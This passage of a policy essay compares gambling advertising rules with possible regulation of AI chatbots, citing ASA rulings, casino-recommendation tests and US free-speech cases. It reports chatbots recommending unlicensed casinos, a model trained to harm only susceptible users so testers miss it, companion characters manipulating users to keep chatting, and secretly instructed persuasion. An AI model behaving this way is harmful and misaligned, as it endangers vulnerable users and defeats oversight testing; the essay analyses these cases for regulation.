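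Goutbeek would go further than the draft rule and restrict advertising on any AI product that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To carry ads, providers would have to show that their product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. This would avoid the need to classify individual questions. It would also cover general chatbots, because it depends on how people use a product, not on how the provider markets it. As a fallback, Goutbeek suggests banning paid influence inside the answers themselves. He argues for doing this now, while the major providers still say they oppose the practice and have no revenue from it to protect.

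Restricting adverts could end the free access they pay for, and some people who confide in a chatbot cannot afford a subscription or a therapist. Goutbeek replies that if such tools treat people, health services should test and provide them, and that if they do not work, nobody loses much when the free version disappears. This overlooks that a chatbot can be a comfort at 3am without being a treatment, and that the person who loses it may have nothing else. The narrower draft rule handles this better, because the free service can still carry ads beside questions about recipes and holidays. The provider gives up only the income from the conversations where an ad is most likely to do harm.

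## Where does the comparison with gambling fail?

British gambling rules are designed for situations with a licensed seller, a known customer, an ad that other people can see, and a loss that can be measured in pounds. Companion apps that give daily rewards are similar enough for the draft rules in the previous section to work. But a chatbot can also push someone towards harm in a private conversation when nobody is selling anything and no money changes hands.

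### When a post becomes an ad

Under the ASA's *Scope of the Code*, a company's own posts count as ads only if they are "directly connected" with supplying goods or services. Two rulings show how broadly the ASA interprets that phrase.

The day before the 2024 British Grand Prix, the betting company Kwiff posted a picture of Sir Lewis Hamilton on X with a line about his "potentially huge weekend". The post contained no odds, offer or invitation to bet. Kwiff called it editorial comment and pointed out that it linked to a sports blog, not a gambling page. But the blog article gave odds on the race, including on Hamilton to win, and linked to Kwiff's betting site. The ASA concluded that the post's purpose was to promote Kwiff's gambling services and upheld the complaint on 22 October 2025 (CMS, *ASA upholds complaint against Eaton Gate Gaming Ltd (t/a Kwiff)*).

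Oddschecker was a harder case because it compares bookmakers' odds and takes no bets itself. In November 2025 it posted on Instagram that Harry Kane was the most backed player to win the Ballon d'Or, football's best-player award, with 32% of bets, and that Norway were the most backed team to win the World Cup. It too called its posts editorial. In *Cyan Blue Odds Ltd*, a ruling named after the company, the ASA accepted that the service "was not itself gambling" but thought the posts promoted placing a bet through it. The ASA found a breach of rule 1.3, the general duty of social responsibility, and used section 16 only as a source of principles. Yang (2026) reported the decision on 27 May in *ASA rules Oddschecker Instagram posts breached social responsibility*.

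The Oddschecker ruling is relevant to extending advertising rules to AI because it means that a go-between can count as advertising gambling without offering any itself. Still, in both cases the ASA could identify what the company gained from the post, which was a customer for a bet.

### Casinos recommended for nothing

In March 2026 the Guardian published a test of Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling*, a summary by the Christian charity CARE, reporters easily got all five chatbots to recommend casinos that have no British licence. Only two offered information for people worried about their gambling.

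*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a wider test by Investigate Europe, a group of journalists that worked with the Guardian. Over two weeks, its reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, and three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites. Some replies made light of the protections that licensed operators must provide. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any unlicensed sites.

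Some of the reporters' questions asked outright for unlicensed casinos, so the three-quarters rate doesn't apply to ordinary users. But ChatGPT and Copilot also named unlicensed casinos when the reporters asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as direct harm to vulnerable people. The tests didn't show such harm, since the people asking were journalists.

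Neither account mentions a casino paying for a recommendation. Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told Investigate Europe that illegal operators flood the web with promotional pages to rank in search results, and that models pick up the sales language in training. If he is right, the casinos aimed their advertising at search engines, and the chatbots repeated the sales pitch in different words.

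An affiliate that published the same recommendation would break the rules, but the ASA's questions don't help with the chatbot, because its provider sells no gambling and no link leads back to a payment. The closest thing in the code is an ordinary search result. According to the ASA's *Remit*, the code applies to pay-per-click ads on search engines but not to the "natural listings". The ASA also says in *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* that it judges ads for AI products and cannot comment on what the products themselves do.

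OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Britain on 11 August 2026. The ads appear below the answers for users on the Free and Go plans and are labelled "Sponsored" (Farnham, Mason and Deamer, *Advertising in ChatGPT*, 2026). CAP warns companies against that label in its guidance because it is ambiguous. The ASA holds ads inside AI services to the same standards as other ads, according to Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025*. A user could therefore see an unpaid answer that praises an illegal casino, which the code does not cover, on the same screen as a paid ad for running shoes, which must meet all the code's general rules.

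A better approach is to put the duty on the provider, whatever its motive. Gambling regulation has a small precedent for this. The ASA's *The odds are… it's an ad! Gambling 'content marketing' and the Code* says that the Gambling Commission expects operators to apply the code's principles even to posts outside the ASA's remit. The Commission can demand this because operators need its licence. AI providers hold no such licence, so Parliament would have to create the duty.

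Some rules for persuasive AI may already exist. On 8 June 2026 a minister, Ian Murray, said that chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act must protect users from illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not specify in that answer which chatbots the Act covers.

For casinos, the practical fix is fairly simple. The Gambling Commission already sends the addresses of illegal sites to Google and Bing so that they can drop them from British search results. SoloAzar, a trade news site, reports that it sent nearly 328,000 addresses between April and December 2025. A model that learned a casino's name in training can still produce it after search engines remove the page, so AI providers would need to check replies against the same list. A list works for casinos because a site either has a British licence or does not, but it would not help with a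 chatbot that keeps praising a legal, very expensive loan.

### Words that change every time

Clearcast's approval of television ads, public complaints and ASA orders not to repeat an ad all depend on many people seeing the same version.

A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so nobody can approve its replies in advance. Complaints would also work badly. One researcher at the University of Bristol was able to complain about the Kwiff post, and another about Oddschecker's, because the posts were public. Nobody outside the company can read other people's chats. A user who gets a manipulative reply sees only that one, and may think it is a one-off even when thousands of people are getting something similar. The ASA ordered that Kwiff's ad "must not appear again in its current form". A chatbot might never repeat a sentence exactly, so its provider could obey such an order without changing anything.

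The code also excludes private correspondence between organisations and customers about existing relationships, and "live oral communications" such as telephone calls. A provider could argue that the first exclusion covers text chats and the second covers voice chats. The ASA should reject this argument for sales messages, since the code expressly covers marketing by email and text, but CAP could prevent the dispute by amending the wording.

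Regulators would have to judge the system by a sample of what it writes, and the choice of test users matters a great deal. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful encouragement only to the susceptible 2% of its simulated users. Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 test conversations that mirror the population, so that 20 of them involve susceptible users, and the chatbot gives harmful replies to one in ten of those. The chance that the regulator sees no harmful reply at all is

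0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Even when the test works, a sample that matches the population will turn up only about two bad replies in 1,000, which a provider could dismiss as glitches. If all 1,000 test users are susceptible, the regulator should find about 100. The sample therefore needs a much higher share of vulnerable users than the population has. The regulator should then publish both failure rates, 10% among susceptible users and 0.2% overall, because either figure alone would mislead people about the size of the risk.

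Somebody also has to check the replies. The ASA has tried using language models to check alcohol ads, and RPC's *ASA publishes results of 'cutting-edge' trial using AI to monitor alcohol ads* reports that the models easily spotted clear breaches but did less well on borderline ads. Many replies to goodbyes are borderline because a friendly question and a ploy to keep someone talking can look alike, so people would have to check a good share of the sample.

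The regulator's final order would also change. Instead of banning a text, the regulator could require the provider to bring harmful replies below a stated rate and to pass the test again after each significant update. A provider can change the behaviour of every copy of its chatbot at once, which no bookmaker can do with its affiliates. But the harmful behaviour could shift to something the test doesn't measure, as it did in the travel-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

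### Heavy use without a loss

A gambling operator can see how much a customer has lost, and losing £2,000 in a month is bad for most people whatever their reasons. Time spent with a chatbot is a much weaker sign of harm. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays the same for ten minutes as for ten hours, and might spend the ten hours working on a dissertation, programming or seeking company during an illness.

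A rise in opened notifications is easier to interpret for a betting app than for an AI system. In a 2023 case study cited by The Regulatory Review, the marketing company Braze boasted that its tools had raised the open rate of push notifications by 199% for DraftKings, an American betting company. On a betting app, most of those extra taps bring somebody closer to a bet. An AI provider could report the same rise because its system had started telling people when a long task was finished.

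Gambling regulators also have evidence from outside the companies. Calls to the Massachusetts gambling helpline rose from 1,378 in 2022 to 3,050 in 2023, though part of the rise may reflect the rule that betting ads must list a helpline. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of people who use chatbots compulsively, so an AI regulator could not copy the Gambling Commission's check on how many customers each operator contacts.

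Time spent would be a poor substitute measure, even if limiting it were lawful, because it counts an hour of French practice the same as an hour of trying to leave a clingy AI character. Virginia passed a law to limit minors' daily time on each social media platform, but a federal court blocked it on free-speech grounds on 27 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked*, 2026).

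A better signal is the gap between what people do and what they said they wanted to do. Suppose the app lets each user set a daily limit L, and u is the time actually spent on a given day. The overshoot for a month is the sum, over its days, of

max(0, u − L).

Two people might each use an app for three hours a day for 30 days. One is finishing a dissertation and has set a daily limit of four hours, so the overshoot, or time spent beyond the limit, is zero. The other has set a limit of one hour and exceeds it by two hours every day, for an overshoot of 60 hours. This measure follows directly from the definition of compulsive use, and the provider can calculate it without reading anyone's conversations.

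Self-set limits have weaknesses as a signal. People who never set a limit produce no signal, and some will set an unrealistically strict one on 1 January and not mind ignoring it by the 10th. Providers would also be tempted to suggest high limits, and the bet365 trial showed how strongly suggested figures affect the limits people choose. A regulator would therefore also want other signs, such as deleting and reinstalling the app several times, or chatting late at night after asking for help with sleep. Where an app sells virtual gifts or currency, spending still works as a signal, much as it does in gambling.

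Matthew Lawrence and Haomin Yan argue in a paper summarised by The Regulatory Review that policymakers should call social media addictive, drawing on the regulation of drugs and gambling. That label might help get a law passed, but the provider would still have to work out which of its heavy users the law covered.

### No licence and no register

GAMSTOP works because licensed operators know who their customers are and must check them against the register, and because it is illegal for a company to take British customers without a licence. Enforcing the licence requirement already takes constant work. SoloAzar reports that the Gambling Commission issued 592 cease-and-desist notices and disrupted more than 600 illegal websites between April and December 2025. The Commission says that some sites outside the system use search terms to find vulnerable customers, and that many have no age checks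 or safer-gambling tools.

A self-exclusion register needs a complete list of providers and a way to identify users, and chatbots lack both. A company needs no licence to launch a chatbot in Britain, so there is no closed list of providers. Many services ask only for an email address, and some let people chat without an account. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download and run on a home computer, which leaves no provider to receive a self-exclusion request.

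Requiring every chatbot to identify every user would partly solve this problem for people who want to lock themselves out, but it would do more harm than good. It would end anonymous use for the larger number of people who ask a chatbot about abuse, sexuality or debt because it doesn't know who they are.

It is also unclear what a self-exclusion scheme for AI would cover. People can give up gambling entirely, but someone who wants to give up an AI companion may need the same chatbot for work. The exclusion would have to apply to a function, so that a general assistant would still draft letters for that user but decline to act as a romantic partner.

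A block on the phone would avoid some of these problems. Users could set their phone to block companion apps for six months, with no way to cancel early, as with GAMSTOP. Apple and Google control most phones, so only two companies would have to build it, and there would be no central register of lonely people that could leak. The block would not stop someone from using a companion website on a laptop.

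Exclusion from a single provider may also work better for AI characters than for gambling. In *Calvert v William Hill*, the judge thought the gambler would have ruined himself with another bookmaker, because bookmakers offer similar odds. A person attached to one AI character can't find that character elsewhere. That would also make exclusion more painful, so an app should offer a gradual version, such as a shrinking daily allowance.

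Regulators worry about downloaded models because nobody can supervise them, but part of the problem goes away when there is no provider. No company earns more when someone talks until 4am to a model on their own computer, so nobody has a commercial reason to make the model discourage them from leaving. The model may still have learned to do this in training. But a company that builds a paid companion app on a downloadable model has the same duties as any other provider.

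### Warnings copy too easily

Legislators like warnings, such as the chatbot reminders in California and New York, because they cost little and fit any product, but the evidence from gambling that warnings work is weak.

In the casino test, ChatGPT told users in Britain to make their own safety checks, but the same reply listed unlicensed casinos. In France, Copilot listed ten sites and added that it did not encourage their use, citing risks such as fraud. Despite the warnings, both replies would have given a reader with a gambling problem the names of places to gamble.

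A chatbot can also undermine its own warning. The small print on a gambling poster stays as the advertiser printed it, but a chatbot character could say that it is software and then add that its relationship with the user is special anyway. Any required notice should therefore appear outside the conversation, in fixed wording that the model cannot comment on unless the user asks.

In the United States, courts may block required warnings. Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms. A federal judge blocked it in November 2025 because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

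Notices are more effective when they give a fact that matters to the decision someone is making. Torrance's worked example made a bonus less attractive by showing how much the customer would have to stake. A companion app could do the equivalent by showing the price of a virtual rose in pounds next to the button that buys it.

### What American free-speech law allows

American legislators have far less room than British ones to restrict advertising, because the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech since 1976. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about an electricity company's advertising, the Court set out the test that still applies to most restrictions:

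- The First Amendment protects the ad only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading.
- The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
- The restriction must directly advance that interest.
- The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment barred the federal government from stopping Louisiana broadcasters from carrying ads for legal private casinos. Federal law allowed tribal casinos to advertise, so the ban could do little to reduce gambling.

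BoyleSports' promotion would have been difficult to ban under this test. The offer was truthful and the betting was legal, and an American state would have had to show that stopping the ad directly reduced harm, whereas the ASA needed only to find that the offer "could lead to" it. The licence code's limits on bonuses would be easier to defend in America, because they control the terms of a deal and leave the operator free to describe it. Similarly, a law against giving AI users credits for daily visits would be much less open to challenge than a law against an AI character saying it will be lonely, because the first regulates a transaction and the second regulates words.

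Requiring users to opt in before a chatbot's memory can be used to sell them things may be legally vulnerable. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using individual doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctor's consent. A rule that stopped providers from using old chats for marketing but allowed every other use would look similar. A broader privacy law that limited most secondary uses of conversations would probably stand a better chance.

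In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, a federal ruling of 5 August, Davila (2026) refused to block California's rule requiring platforms to get a parent's consent before giving minors a personalised feed. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that their feeds expressed a message, roughly that the user would find this interesting. Davila replied that the algorithm only predicts what will keep each person engaged, and called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila considered content moderation different because the company decides what it disapproves of.

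Other courts have reasoned differently. In a case about Florida's ban on certain addictive features for minors, appeals judges thought the law affected speech but was probably neutral about its content, and neutral laws face an easier test (Goldman, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, 2025, a law professor's hostile account of the ruling). In December 2025 another judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that companies know can have harmful effects, because it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025).

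| State law for minors on social media | Decision | AI rule that raises a similar question |
|---|---|---|
| California: parental consent for personalised feeds | Not blocked, August 2026 | Limits on systems tuned to keep people engaged |
| Florida: ban on listed addictive features | Probably neutral about content, November 2025 | Ban on streaks and timed rewards |
| Arkansas: ban on features known to cause harm | Blocked, December 2025 | General ban on harmful design |
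| Virginia: daily time limits | Blocked, February 2026 | Caps on time with a companion |
| Colorado: health information | Blocked, November 2025 | Required warnings |

All five decisions are preliminary, and a law that covered adults would probably fare worse. The decisions in the table still suggest that a law is more likely to survive if it names specific features than if it bans harm in general. But in an earlier round of the California case, Davila's court blocked even a very specific rule, which by default stopped notifications to children during certain hours.

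### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

None of those laws dealt with words that a machine composes. The leading ruling on that came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit the Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her son's death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of a company's chatbots was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. The company had compared chatbots to other protected media, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike. Courthouse News quotes her objection that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). She did let the company assert its users' own right to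 receive what the chatbots wrote.

A company's ability to rely on its users' rights may matter more than the headline, because it lets the company contest a rule without proving that a chatbot, or its maker, is a speaker. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, mocks the judge's doubt about words being speech and suspects that the defence lawyers saw an invitation to change her mind later. The case settled before they could try. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that people can recognise the tragedy without giving up free-speech principles, and that the Supreme Court has often faced disturbing speech. The question is still being litigated in a Florida suit over a campus shooting, where a widow has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting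 Suit*).

Goldman and TechFreedom are probably right that courts will treat most chatbot replies as speech of some kind, since people read them for their meaning. That would not protect every reply equally. If a provider instructs its character to beg users to stay, the company has chosen the message, and Davila's reasoning about feeds no longer helps the state. But the message promotes the company's own product, so a court could treat it as commercial speech, which gets no protection if it misleads. A character's claim to be heartbroken is arguably misleading when its maker has no reason to think it feels anything. A court could first have to decide these questions in a case about Washington's law against manipulative engagement with minors.

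### Persuasion with nothing for sale

Gambling codes offer no guidance on political persuasion. The CAP Code excludes political ads. It also excludes marketing for causes and ideas in unpaid space, unless the marketing asks for donations. Its introduction says the ASA "does not arbitrate between conflicting ideologies".

The omission is sensible. Section 16 can forbid even true statements because regulators broadly agree on the harm they want to prevent, but there is no such agreement about political persuasion. Chatbots can shift opinions in a single conversation, mostly by supplying facts. Someone who changes their mind about universal basic income this way may have been manipulated or may have learned something. A regulator with the power to decide which had happened, and to punish the provider, would be more dangerous than the chatbots. In the United States, it would also restrict political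 speech, which courts protect most strongly.

Rules about who is behind the persuasion avoid that difficulty. Velez and colleagues gave an assistant secret instructions to argue against each user's view. A law could require providers to disclose any instruction or payment to favour one side, without anyone having to judge that side. British election law already requires much digital campaign material to name its promoter. Disclosure would not change many minds, judging by the small effect of the "Sponsored" label in the e-book experiment, but it would give journalists and opponents something to check. Hidden persuasion had very little effect in ordinary use, so there is little case for stronger rules.

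Disclosure fails when a model's bias doesn't come from an instruction that could be disclosed. If the bias comes from the model's training data, as it apparently did with the casino recommendations, the provider may not know about it. Outside researchers could find out by asking the model to argue opposite sides of many questions and comparing how strongly it argues each side.
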